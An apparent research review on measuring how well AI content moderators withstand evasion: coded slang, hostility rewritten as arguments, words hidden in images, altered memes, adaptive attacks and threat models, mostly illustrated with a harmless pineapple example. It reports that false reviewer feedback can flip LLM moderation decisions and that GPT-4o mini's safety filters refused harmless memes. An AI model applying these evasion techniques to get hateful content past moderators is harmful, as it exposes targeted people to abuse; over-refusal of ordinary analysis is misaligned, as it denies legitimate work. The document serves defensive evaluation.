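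Extremist groups often develop vocabulary to exclude or mislead outsiders. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to define such terms and had specialists in the groups' online language check the answers. For one misogynist forum, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model was given only the term, and 90.3% when it was also given full instructions and ten posts that used the term. Crowd workers would probably also need examples, so their failure to understand a term is poor evidence that its intended audience would fail too. Some of this vocabulary also appears in harmless conversation, so understanding a term isn't enough to show that a post is hateful.

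*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared insiders with outsiders directly by testing 100 slang expressions on 24 users (aged 11 to 14), 18 parents, 12 professional human reviewers and four language models. Claude did best of the four models.

| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
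| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Human reviewers | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |

The groups were small, and the researchers scored the answers against young users' own interpretations, which favours young participants. Even so, the gap in recognising harm is very large. A bully can send a message that the victim understands immediately but most human reviewers don't, so sending reviewers more posts won't help much unless they know the slang.

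### Posts that need their thread

One expression tested was "let him cook". Under a video of a skilled player, it means to let him continue because he is doing well, but after a weak player's boast it can be mockery. A reader who sees only the comment can't tell which meaning the writer intended.

A similar problem can arise on the pineapple platform. If someone asks "What makes every pizza better?" and another user replies "The fruit in your profile picture", only people who can see both the question and the picture will understand that the reply praises the banned topping. An annotator who saw only the reply would probably say the meaning was lost, and the researcher would discard a successful evasion. Guo's RedNote sample excludes such comments.

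Researchers should show the human readers whatever the post's real audience would have seen. They could then run the moderator twice, with and without the thread. If it catches the reply only when it has the thread, the platform can fix the weakness by giving the moderator more context. If it misses the reply both times, the missing thread can't be the only problem.

### Hostility rewritten as an argument

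Writers can also keep a hostile message while removing everything a rule forbids. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) built a test from 4,745 hateful posts in existing datasets. A language model extracted the hostile view from each post and rewrote it as an argument. The new text combines a widely shared value with a claim about the group and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. A harmless example about pineapple would be "A good topping adds sweetness to a salty dish. Pineapple is sweet."

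The team also made two vaguer versions of each argument. One refers to the group only indirectly, and the other also uses disclaimers and insinuation. Three annotators checked 500 examples of each version. The table shows how many texts 12 moderators detected on average, and how often most annotators could infer the hostile view and identify the group.

| Version | Detected | Hostile view clear | Group clear |
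|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | – | – |
| Argument | 43.5% | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| Argument with indirect reference | 32.9% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Disclaimers and insinuation | 21.2% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

Lost meaning can explain only part of the fall in detection. The moderators missed 78.8% of the vaguest texts, while annotators failed to recognise the hostile view in 36% of them. Even if the moderators missed all of that 36%, they still missed about two-thirds of the texts in which annotators recognised the hostile view, or about 43% of all the vaguest texts. They missed only 23% of the original posts.

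A bigger difficulty is that the texts may not break any rule. Su and colleagues call them "policy-compliant" because they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats, and annotators checked this. A moderator that passes such a text may therefore be applying the platform's policy correctly. Morris and colleagues give a harmless example of the same problem. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English.

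A platform that wants to remove arguments like these also needs to know how many legitimate arguments its moderator would remove. SoftHateBench's detection scores cover only hateful texts, so they don't measure this. The risk of removing legitimate arguments is greatest in politics, where hostile arguments often resemble ordinary policy proposals.

Su and colleagues argue that the models miss these texts mainly because they fail to reconstruct the missing steps of the argument. Adding the unstated premise raised the detection rate of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on the vaguest texts from 23.0% to 92.4%. But the premise typically blames the group openly for some harm, so adding it restores much of the explicit hostility that the rewriting had removed. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that better reasoning alone would catch these texts.

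### Testing the right readers

Which readers need to understand an evasive post depends on what its writer wants. Someone spreading hate to the general public needs ordinary users to understand it, and most people who use algospeak also need ordinary users to understand them. Someone posting to an extremist group needs only its members to understand, and someone harassing a particular person needs that person to understand. Researchers should say which audience they have in mind and recruit readers from it. If recruiting members would be unsafe or unethical, they should recruit specialists who know the audience's language instead.

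These readers should see the altered post and its thread but not the original wording. Asking them to explain the post in their own words, as Mehta and Giunchiglia did with young users, is a harder test than asking how readable it looks, because people may overestimate how much they have understood. A language model could help sort the explanations if people check a random sample of its decisions.

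Human reviewers who know the intended meaning should then decide separately whether the altered post still breaks the rule. Suppose 70 of 100 altered posts pass the moderator, the intended readers understand 56 of them, and the reviewers decide that 45 of those 56 still break the rule. The attack success rate is 70% without either check, and 45% if a post must be readable and still break the rule. The other 11 readable posts may still be hostile, but the platform would have to change its rule to stop them.

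## Can text-only tests measure evasion through images and memes?

A text-only test can't include a reply like "The fruit in your profile picture", whose meaning depends on a picture. The same problem applies to memes, which usually combine a picture with a short caption. How well a moderator's score on text predicts its performance on memes depends on where in the meme the hateful message is.

### Three ways to put a message in an image

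On the pineapple platform, someone could post a photo of a beach with "Pineapple makes every pizza better" printed across it. To catch this, the platform needs text recognition software, which finds the letters in an image and turns them into ordinary text that a text moderator can check.

Someone else could post a photo of a pineapple with the caption "This makes every pizza better." Neither the photo nor the caption praises the banned topping on its own, so the moderator has to interpret them together.

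A third person could post a drawing of a submarine, the group's code for pineapple. A moderator might identify the submarine correctly and still pass the drawing, because it lacks the cultural knowledge to link it to pineapple.

One meme can require all of these abilities. A tester can find out which one a moderator lacks by adding a transcript of the words in the image, then an explanation of any symbols. If the moderator catches the meme with only the transcript, it had trouble reading the words. If it also needs the explanation, it lacked knowledge of the symbols. If it misses the meme even with both, it probably failed to combine the parts.

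In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, Van and Wu (2025) tested GPT-4o on memes with and without a transcript of the caption. It judged 75.5% of memes correctly without the transcript and 75.0% with it, so it had little trouble reading ordinary printed captions.

### Words that people can read but models can't

Unusual lettering causes far more trouble. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed a key word from each harmful sentence, hid it in a generated picture and printed the rest of the sentence at the top or bottom. In some pictures, objects such as seashells spelled out the word. In others, the word emerged from slight changes in brightness or from the arrangement of people and things in the scene. As a control, the team also showed the same text in black on white.

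The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images as input), and for four people who knew the pictures contained hidden words.

| How the word appeared | Words the model read | Posts the model judged harmful | Words people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 100% | 97.5% | – |
| Spelled with objects | 73.7% | 78.0% | 97.0% |
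| Changes in brightness | 4.2% | 15.8% | 98.3% |
| Arrangement of the scene | 0.6% | 11.3% | 95.8% |

Most of the model's misses were failures of text recognition, since it interpreted the messages correctly when it could read them. None of the 12 models tested read more than 2.1% of the words formed by the arrangement of a scene, though newer models may do better.

Many people also missed the message when they weren't told to look for hidden words. Among 114 such participants, between 64% and 89% recognised the posts as harmful, depending on the type of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. Those figures may be too high, because each participant saw only six posts, all harmful.

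Some image moderators miss hateful words even when they are in plain view. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave six image classifiers 23 images that openly displayed a slur or hateful slang term. Google's SafeSearch flagged none of them, and the best classifier, Q16, flagged 16 (70%). When the team hid the same words in pictures of harmless scenes, Q16 flagged 20.9% of the images in which people could still read them. A platform that used only SafeSearch on images would miss these words even when openly displayed, however well its text moderator did on HateCheck.

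### The Hateful Memes dataset

Much of the research on memes that are hateful only when caption and picture are combined uses Hateful Memes, a dataset of 10,000 memes created by Facebook's AI researchers. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (*The Hateful Memes Challenge*, 2020) started with more than a million images from public groups in the United States. Annotators rebuilt selected memes by placing the original captions over licensed stock photos that kept the meaning.

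They then tried to make harmless versions of each hateful meme by changing as little as possible. In the pineapple example, one harmless version would put "This makes every pizza better" over a photo of basil, and another would put "This grows in the tropics" over the original pineapple. A moderator that looks only at captions must treat the basil version and the original meme alike because they have the same caption, so it will get one of them wrong.

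Half of the 1,000 test memes are hateful. According to the dataset's labels, 40% of the test set is hateful only when the caption and photo are combined, and another 10% has a caption or photo that is hateful by itself, almost always the caption. The harmless half consists of altered versions of hateful memes (40% of the test set) and unrelated memes (10%).

These proportions limit even an ideal text moderator. If it judged every caption perfectly on its own, it would catch the 10% of memes with a hateful part and pass the rest, giving 60% accuracy but only 20% recall. In the original experiments, a BERT classifier that saw only the captions was 62.8% accurate.

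However, the labels may exaggerate this limit. When Van and Wu asked GPT-4o to sort the 490 hateful test memes, it judged 311 of the captions hateful on their own. If GPT-4o was right, a perfect text moderator would catch 63% of the hateful memes instead of 20%.

Human judgments partly support GPT-4o. Van and Wu randomly replaced either the caption or the photo of each meme, and raters still considered 39.8% of the results hateful. If only a fifth of the original memes had a part that was hateful by itself, random replacement would have left that part in place in about a tenth of them. Some replacements will also have failed for other reasons, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because only 11.6% of the results remained hateful when the team chose which part to replace. More of the captions are probably hateful by themselves than the dataset's designers intended.

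The Hateful Memes dataset can't measure how well a system reads text in images, because it supplies the captions as text. Kiela and colleagues also removed slurs from it, because a slur is hateful without any picture.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Models have nearly caught up with the people who took the original test. The table gives accuracy on the 1,000 test memes.

| Moderator | Year | Accuracy |
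|---|---|---|
| BERT, captions only | 2020 | 62.8% |
| Best original model, captions and photos | 2020 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o with a definition of hate (Van and Wu) | 2025 | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the dataset | 2025 | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the dataset | 2026 | 83.5% |
| People | 2020 | 84.7% |

The 82.1% comes from *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their system also had an AUROC of 91.1%, meaning it scored the hateful meme higher in 91.1% of random pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme. The best original model's AUROC was 75.4%. Prompts matter here too, since GPT-4o was only 65.0% accurate in the team's comparison.

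Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) achieved the 83.5% in *Learn Before You Judge*. They first trained their model on background knowledge about each training meme, partly from Wikipedia, then on the labels, and finally on the memes it was least sure about. The model was 63.4% accurate before any of this training.

High scores on Hateful Memes don't guarantee good results on other memes. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a set of functional tests modelled on HateCheck. They designed 500 memes to test 25 abilities and made ten versions of each meme, changing only the targeted group. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 74.2% on Hateful Memes but 58.4% on the new test. Flagging every meme in the new test would have scored 66.7%, because two-thirds of them are hateful.

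GPT-5-mini's F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was 0.50. This score and its accuracy imply that it flagged about 74% of the hateful memes and about 73% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that altered fonts were the largest source of false alarms for GPT-5-mini and the other models whose errors they analysed. They suggest that the models misread the friendly words in a harmless meme but still recognised the name of the group.

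Other researchers have extended the idea of paired memes. *Labels or Input?* (2025) adds 2,479 generated neutral versions to Hateful Memes. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) pairs the same picture with an openly hateful, an implicitly hateful and a harmless caption. This tests whether a moderator responds to the caption, but a text-only moderator might do well without seeing the pictures. To test whether a moderator interprets the picture and caption together, the set would also need to pair the same caption with different pictures.

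### When a model refuses to answer

Some models refuse to examine a meme. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set and got usable results for 487. The model refused to judge 144 of them. When the researchers resubmitted those 144 pictures without the captions, it refused 72 again.

They conclude that a safety filter for pictures caused half of the refusals and a separate filter for text caused the other half, and that these filters stopped the model from considering pictures and text together. The evidence for the picture filter is fairly good, since the model refused those pictures even without the text. It rejected some harmless ones, including a common meme image of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio.

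The evidence for a text filter is weaker because the researchers never submitted the captions alone. When the model refused a captioned picture but accepted the picture alone, they assumed the caption was responsible. But a model that refused because of the combined meaning of the caption and picture would have produced the same result.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its refusals. Selvanayagam and Kurti counted each refusal as a decision that the meme was hateful. On that basis, the model caught 113 of 125 hateful memes, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flagged 104 of 362 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 76%.

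The paper doesn't report how many of the 144 refused memes were hateful, but at least 40 must have been, since only 104 harmless memes counted as flagged. If a platform let refused memes through, recall would be 58% at most. Recall therefore depends on how refusals are handled, even when the model's answers are the same, so a study should report refusals separately and state how the platform would handle them. Sending them all to human reviewers would be expensive, as 30% of the memes in this sample would need review.

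Xu and colleagues excluded commercial models such as OpenAI's from their comparison because safety filters might block the answers. The 83.5% is therefore not evidence that a small trained model beats the strongest commercial ones.

### Pictures with a coded meaning

Automated moderators can learn to recognise well-known symbols. Qu's team also tested Q16 on 39 images that openly displayed hate symbols, and it flagged 33. But the images covered only 18 types of symbol, including the swastika and the Confederate flag, which many people would recognise. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well Q16 would detect a symbol that a group had recently adopted.

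Background knowledge seems to help somewhat. When Xu's team skipped the training stage that used Wikipedia, accuracy on Hateful Memes fell from 83.5% to 80.4%. An encyclopedia is less useful for new codes, which may spread before anyone has written an article about them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a qualitative study of vision-language models' explanations, lists coded hate among the models' failures. It also describes memes that the models classified correctly for the wrong reasons, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that a model recognized the code.

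Knowledge of one culture may not carry over to another. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) found that translating memes before checking them made detection worse, while prompts in the meme's own language and a single worked example improved it. Translation can keep a caption's literal meaning but lose the association that made the meme hateful.

### Altering the text, the picture or both

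Once a moderator can judge ordinary memes, researchers can measure how much worse it does on altered ones. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) applied nine fixed alterations to memes from three datasets and tested three models. They used Google's text recognition to read the captions, so their results include reading errors.

Three alterations targeted the text by blurring it, adding specks to it or placing the word "love" in tiny letters somewhere in the image. Five distorted the whole image with specks, newspaper-style dots or scattered pixels. The last combined the word "love" with specks over the whole image. The table shows the percentage drop in F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

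| Dataset | Text altered | Image altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | −0.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Misogynistic memes | 0.7% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| COVID-19 and US politics | 2.6% | 12.9% | 5.7% |

Some drops were much larger than the averages. Heavily scattered pixels lowered scores on the COVID-19 and politics memes by 25% to 28%, depending on the model.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that altering images harms detection more than altering text. But their image alterations also affected the captions, so some of the harm may have come from failures to read the text. They could have separated the two effects by distorting the picture and leaving the caption clear. The "both" column isn't a worst case, because it covers only one combination of alterations and leaves out the most damaging distortion.

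The team chose alterations that it believed would leave the message intact, but did not report testing this with readers. Its three models also predate modern vision-language models, which may be less affected by specks and blur. The more recent studies by Li's and Qu's teams have better controls, because they compare hidden words or symbols with the same ones in plain view and check whether people can see the hidden versions.

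### Fixed and adaptive tests for images

An evader can alter an image in many more ways than a sentence, such as by changing its colours, lettering, background or layout, so a fixed test covers a smaller share of the possible changes. An adaptive attack, like the one Debenedetti's team ran against a detector of sexual images, can search through more of them.

The image tests described here are mostly fixed. HateProof applied the same alterations to every model it tested, and Qu's team did not tailor its pictures to each moderator. Li's team came slightly closer to an adaptive attack by favouring pictures whose hidden words a text recognition program had trouble finding at full size.

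*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that a later Hateful Memes test set includes new harmless memes that the organisers chose because VisualBERT, one of the original models, had misjudged them. This makes the test set slightly adaptive, but the added memes measure false alarms instead of evasion. They may also be unusually hard only for VisualBERT and similar models.

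An adaptive attack that depends on tiny changes to individual pixels may stop working once the image is uploaded, because platforms usually compress and resize images, and compression discards fine detail. People also repost images as screenshots, which can alter them further. Large changes, such as an unusual font, are more likely to survive. Attacks on text avoid this problem because a misspelled word stays the same when someone copies it.

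Hidden words may even become easier to read when a picture is blurred or shrunk. Qu's annotators could see the message in 540 pictures only after the team had blurred, shrunk or similarly altered them. In Li's study, participants recognised more of the harmful posts on phones than on computers, although only 17 participants used a computer.

A tester should therefore compress and resize each altered image as the platform does. The moderator should receive the version the platform would give it, and human readers should see the version that would appear in their feed.

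The attack success rate also depends on how quickly readers must notice the message. Qu's team generated 1,860 pictures. Annotators saw the message at once in 1,031 and with help in another 540, but couldn't read it in the remaining 289. Q16 missed about 1,208 of the 1,571 readable pictures, so the attack succeeded with 65% of all the pictures generated. If readers must see the message at once, the rate falls to 41%. The annotators knew which messages to look for, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

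### Matching known images

Platforms can match new images against known ones, as Meta does. This is fast and works even if no model can interpret the meme.

A simple matching program shrinks each image to a grid of eight by eight grey squares. It records a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every other square, so 64 digits represent the image. It compares two images by counting the digits that differ.

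Suppose the pineapple platform has removed one meme and treats any image that differs from it by eight digits or fewer as a copy. These numbers are invented.

| New image | Digits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 2 | Match |
| Same photo, caption changed to "This ruins every pizza" | 3 | Match |
| Same caption, different photo of a pineapple | 29 | No match |

The program catches the copy but also removes a harmless meme, because changing a few words hardly affects the brightness of the squares. It misses the new variant, although people would read it the same way as the original.

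To build the Hateful Memes dataset, Kiela's annotators replaced the pictures in real memes with stock photos that preserved the meaning. A matching program that knew every original could have missed many of the rebuilt versions. A program that knew the rebuilt hateful memes would wrongly flag the harmless versions that use the same photos with new captions.

Mei's team used a more flexible kind of matching. Their system converts each meme's picture and caption into a single list of numbers, finds the most similar labelled memes and classifies the new meme by a vote among their labels. It is trained to separate memes that look alike but have opposite labels.

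The team tested this on the COVID-19 and politics memes after training only on Hateful Memes. One model was 48.5% accurate with ordinary training and 81.9% accurate with the team's training and voting method. The method still needs labelled memes that resemble the new one, so it will be least reliable when a symbol or joke first appears.

A test for matching should include copies, new variants and harmless lookalikes, with a separate score for each. If 900 of 1,000 hateful posts are copies of one known meme and the rest are new variants, a program that catches only the copies has a recall of 90%, even though it misses every new variant.

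### How much hate is in images

A text-only test score is most useful for words printed in an image. If text recognition reads 90% of captions correctly and the text moderator catches 80% of hateful sentences, the two together should catch about 72% of hateful captions. The real figure will be lower if evaders choose lettering that the software reads badly.

Text-only tests show almost nothing about how well a moderator handles memes whose caption and picture are hateful only together, because allowing the caption is the correct decision when it is judged alone. For pictures that carry a group's coded meanings, tests with the group's code words can show whether a moderator recognises those words, but not whether it would recognise the same idea in a drawing.

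How much this matters depends on how often people use each form. The table applies the same invented recall figures to two platforms.

| Form of hate | Recall | Share of hate, platform A | Share of hate, platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Text in an image | 72% | 20% | 30% |
| Hateful only together | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Coded picture | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Overall recall | | 72% | 52% |

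A text-only test would give both platforms a score of 80%, which is a fair estimate for platform A but far too high for platform B. We can't tell from Hateful Memes which platform is more typical, because the dataset's designers chose its mix of memes.

Platforms could measure how much hate appears in text and how much in images by having experts label a random sample of posts, including the images, and record where each hateful message appears. They could also check how often users whose text posts were removed soon repost the same message as an image. If many do, a stricter text moderator may move hate into images without reducing it much, even though its score on a text-only test would rise.

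## What a realistic threat model should specify

Tests of the same moderator can give different results because their designers assume different evaders. HateBench's attacker reads exact scores and makes hundreds of attempts, while someone chatting on Twitch sees only whether a message appeared. Either assumption can be reasonable, but readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing which one the tester made. A threat model should state that assumption, along with what the evader spends or risks on each attempt and how the defender can respond.

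Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers should base their rules for what an attacker can do on real settings. They reviewed more than 50 papers on defending machine learning models, mostly image classifiers. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random example and may change it only slightly. Many cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer's team could not find a real product whose attackers needed an undetectable change. One popular example was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it, but anyone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead.

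Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made a similar complaint about attacks on text. People who post offensive messages want them to pass moderation with the meaning intact, and it doesn't matter if readers notice odd spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore put getting past the moderator, keeping the meaning and using few queries ahead of small changes and good grammar. They also assumed that evaders see only the moderator's decisions and know nothing about language technology.

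ROCKET is an attack built from simple tricks that real posters use. The table compares it with published attacks against a BERT classifier on Davidson's tweets, with hateful and offensive tweets combined into one class. An attack counts as successful even if the altered text is unreadable. People separately rated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how well altered toxic texts kept their meaning.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning kept |
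|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, more changes | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

TextFooler succeeded more than 96% of the time in HateBench, where it could see the classifier's scores. The classifiers were different, and TextFooler was designed to use scores, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much scores help an attacker. But a tester who ran only TextFooler and PWWS, and let them see only decisions, would have thought this classifier was fairly safe, even though simple tricks defeated it most of the time.

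Results can differ widely even for the same attack on the same moderator. DeepWordBug got 78.2% of texts past Perspective in HateBench but only 32.4% in Yang and colleagues' 2026 study of visual layout. Yang's team used a higher threshold and included texts that Perspective had missed before any alteration. Both differences should have raised the team's figure, so the gap must come from something else, such as which texts each team chose or how it ran the attack.

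### What the evader wants and who must understand

An evader's goal affects how much freedom they have. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable content onto a social network. Suppose the moderator on the pineapple platform catches 90% of rule-breaking posts. Someone who needs to publish one exact slogan may have to disguise it, but a troll can submit ten different posts unaltered. If the moderator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A test that averages success over a fixed list of posts underestimates the troll's chance of success, because the troll needs only one post to get through.

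Gilmer and colleagues found that many of the defences they reviewed increased errors on ordinary examples, so an attacker who changed nothing would succeed more often than if there were no defence.

The audience determines how obvious a disguise can be. Gilmer's team gives the example of people who illegally stream a boxing match and crop the picture to avoid detection. Their viewers tolerate the cropping because they want to see the match. Someone who posts an insult for strangers to read can't expect the same tolerance. If the threat model doesn't name the audience, testers may recruit the wrong readers and reject a code word that its intended audience understands.

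The tester also has to specify how people will check that altered posts keep their meaning. Le and colleagues note that the developers of TextBugger, VIPER and DeepWordBug generally assumed that their changes preserved it. The attack success rate will probably be too high unless readers who haven't seen the original check the meaning and human reviewers confirm that each altered post still breaks the rule.

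### What the evader knows, learns and pays

A realistic threat model should specify what knowledge evaders have before their first attempt, such as the type of model a platform uses, and what feedback they get from each attempt. If a tester reports neither, readers can't tell whether an attack requires a copy of the model or just an ordinary account. Gilmer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier security researchers that a test may be too pessimistic if it assumes the attacker knows everything.

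An attacker's success also depends on the query budget, meaning how many attempts the attacker gets. Yang's team reported results for one attempt and for up to three, because repeated attempts can lead to rate limits, account restrictions or human review. With one attempt, none of the ten moderators tested caught more than 17% of the altered posts in any category of harm. Further attempts got more posts through, but with versions that were harder to read. In the study's reader tests, 92% of participants recognised the harmful message in the version the attack tried first, compared with 86% for the least readable of the three. A tester should therefore report both success and readability at each budget.

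Flagged attempts harm evaders the most, so testers should count them separately and report how many accounts the attack would use up. Otherwise, an attack that gets 20 accounts banned can look as easy to carry out as one that gets none banned.

A threat model should specify whether evaders have minutes or weeks to find a wording, and whether the post needs to stay up for an hour or a year. A tester who ignores how long the post needs to stay up might count a removal after 24 hours as a success for the platform, even if the evader only wanted people to see the post during a football match.

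### Which changes are allowed

The threat model should list the kinds of change an evader may make and the media they may use. If it allows only spelling changes, a moderator can pass the test while missing the same message in an image. The test exaggerates the danger if it allows formatting that the platform doesn't support. Yang's team checked which text formatting ordinary users could apply on five sites, including Reddit and YouTube, and repeated the attack without one kind of formatting that Reddit lacks. The attack still got every post past at least one of the moderators within three attempts.

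Whether an altered message must look natural depends on who else will see it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. An obvious disguise may also draw reports from users who dislike the message. A test that allows only subtle changes will miss crude evasion that works, while one that ignores appearance may overestimate how long a crude disguise will last.

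### Cooperation and the platform's response

When evaders share results, the threat model should specify how many people are in the group, how many attempts they make in total and what they tell each other. A query budget set for one account underestimates what the group can do, but assuming perfect sharing overestimates it.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first and whether the contest repeats. If evaders must settle on a method before the defender trains the moderator, the defender can collect examples and learn to recognise it. If the moderator is fixed first, evaders can search for its weaknesses indefinitely. On a real platform the two sides take turns, and coded wording can spread within days. A test against an unchanging moderator can't show how long an evasion will keep working. Gilmer's team suggests keeping whole families of changes out of the training data and testing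 on those, so that a moderator can't score well only because it was trained on the attack in the test.

Human reviewers and user reports can catch what an automated moderator misses. Gilmer and colleagues point out that user reports may let a site manage with a fairly weak classifier. If a study leaves out reviewers and reports, its attack success rate may exaggerate how much hate stays online. But adding people can also create a weakness. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, found that false feedback from a supposed reviewer can make language models reverse correct moderation decisions.

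### Three evaders and the tests that fit them

No single test represents everyone who tries to get past a moderator. The table describes three invented evaders.

| | Casual user | Persistent poster | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Post one comment | Get a removed message back up | Keep many posts up |
| Knowledge | Spellings seen elsewhere | Which earlier posts the platform removed | Probable type of moderator |
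| Feedback | Almost none | Visible removals | Scores from a surrogate, and members' results |
| Attempts | One | A few, from one account | Thousands on the surrogate, fewer on the platform |
| Time | Seconds | Hours or days | Weeks |
| Best test | Fixed test made from a recent field sample | Adaptive attack with decisions only | Adaptive attack on a surrogate, then transfer |

A casual user doesn't search for ways past the filter, so an adaptive attack would overstate this user's chances of evading it. A better test uses spellings that people have recently written on the platform, as Le's team did with older comments. These spellings should appear about as often as they do in real posts, and the test should include a plainly spelled version of each post. It also needs regular updates, because casual users copy whatever is popular.

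To model the persistent poster, the attack should use only the information the platform shows its users and stop when a real account would be restricted. *EvoHarmBench* comes fairly close, but its attack gets more feedback and more attempts than one person would, so its average success rate of 80.3% is probably higher than a persistent poster would achieve. ROCKET's feedback is more realistic, but Chen and colleagues tested it on only one older classifier.

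An organised group can practise on a surrogate model of the moderator without risking any accounts. The tester should use a surrogate that such a group could plausibly obtain, then submit the best results to the real moderator. A copy trained on the platform's private data would make the group look too capable. The test should include posts that were not used to develop the attack, because members will want to reuse a successful strategy on other messages. The tester should repeat the test after the platform updates its moderator to see how well the group's strategies still work.

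### From test results to recall on the platform

A simple formula combines the results for plain and evasive hate:

*R* = (1 − *e*) × *R*<sub>plain</sub> + *e* × *R*<sub>evasive</sub>.

*R* is the moderator's recall on all hateful posts on the platform, and *e* is the share of those posts that are evasive. The other two terms are its recall on plainly worded hate and on evasive hate. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.2. If 20% of hateful posts are evasive, *R* is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. If half are evasive, *R* falls to 0.55, although the moderator hasn't changed.

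Each term needs different evidence. A clean benchmark gives a rough estimate of recall on plain hate, but plainly worded posts from a random field sample give a better one. Only a random field sample can estimate *e*, because in any other test the researchers decide how many evasive posts to include. The sample also gives current recall on evasive hate, as long as experts can decode the posts. An adaptive attack estimates how low that recall could fall if evaders became as effective as the attack, so using its result in the formula gives a possible future recall rather than today's.

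Recall on evasive hate is an average over different forms of evasion, and fixed tests can help explain it by measuring each form separately. In the same illustration, fixed tests might show that the moderator catches 30% of misspellings but only 5% of sound-alikes and code words. If misspellings make up 60% of evasive posts, recall is 20%. If their share falls to 20% because posters switch to the other forms, recall drops to 10%.

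The formula can also help a platform choose between moderators. Suppose a second moderator catches 85% of plain hate and 50% of evasive hate, with the same false positive rate. It catches less hate than the original if nobody evades, but more if *e* is above about 14%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of image classifiers. One defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another resisted attacks better than the undefended model but was never the best choice.

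But the terms can affect one another. If the platform improves its recall on plain hate, more people may start disguising their posts, as Instagram users did after the hashtag restrictions. Suppose that, in the original example, recall on plain hate rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but *e* rises from 20% to 30%. Total recall then falls from 0.76 to about 0.73. The platform may still have less hate overall if other people stop posting it, so it should track the number of hateful posts that stay up as well as recall.

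### False positives and uncertainty

Before running any evasion test, the tester should choose a false positive rate, such as 1% of ordinary harmless posts, because nobody can evade a moderator that blocks everything. The tester should then set the threshold to match that rate and keep it the same for every test. If a language model gives only decisions, the tester can adjust the prompt until the false positive rate is close to the target.

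A low overall false positive rate can hide mistakes on harmless posts with unusual spelling. If 1% of harmless posts contain altered words, a moderator could flag them all and raise its false positive rate by only one percentage point. The test therefore needs a separate false positive rate for harmless posts with the same alterations as the hateful ones.

A stricter threshold won't fix every weakness. Yang's team tested its attack on Perspective and Microsoft's service at a range of thresholds, and even the best ones gave little protection.

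Every result also needs an uncertainty range that reflects how the tester chose the posts. When EvoHarmBench repeated its attack on the same 20 clusters, average success rates hardly changed, but success on individual clusters ranged from 40% to 100%. The repeated runs show how much results vary by chance in the rewriting, but not how much they would change with other clusters. If clusters' success rates typically differ from the average by 15 points, a sample of 20 gives a margin of error of nearly seven points. No statistical range accounts for the possibility that a better attacker would succeed more often.

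### A sample report

The final table reports results for an imaginary moderator on the pineapple platform. The testers froze version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.7 and gave it each post's text, images and thread. They drew 25,000 random posts from one week and had experts label them. The experts found 1,250 posts that broke the rule, 1,000 plainly and 250 evasively. For hate speech at HateDay's prevalence of 0.7%, finding 1,250 violating posts would require labelling nearly 180,000 posts.

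An attack in the table succeeds only if the post passes the moderator, its intended readers understand it without seeing the original, and human reviewers agree that it still breaks the rule. The casual user copies spellings collected that month. The persistent poster has two days, sees only which posts are removed, and may alter text or images. The organised group has two weeks, a surrogate model trained on public posts, and 300 submissions shared among 20 accounts.

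| Measurement | Posts | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless posts flagged | 23,750 | 1.0% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Altered harmless posts flagged | 500 | 6% | 4–8% |
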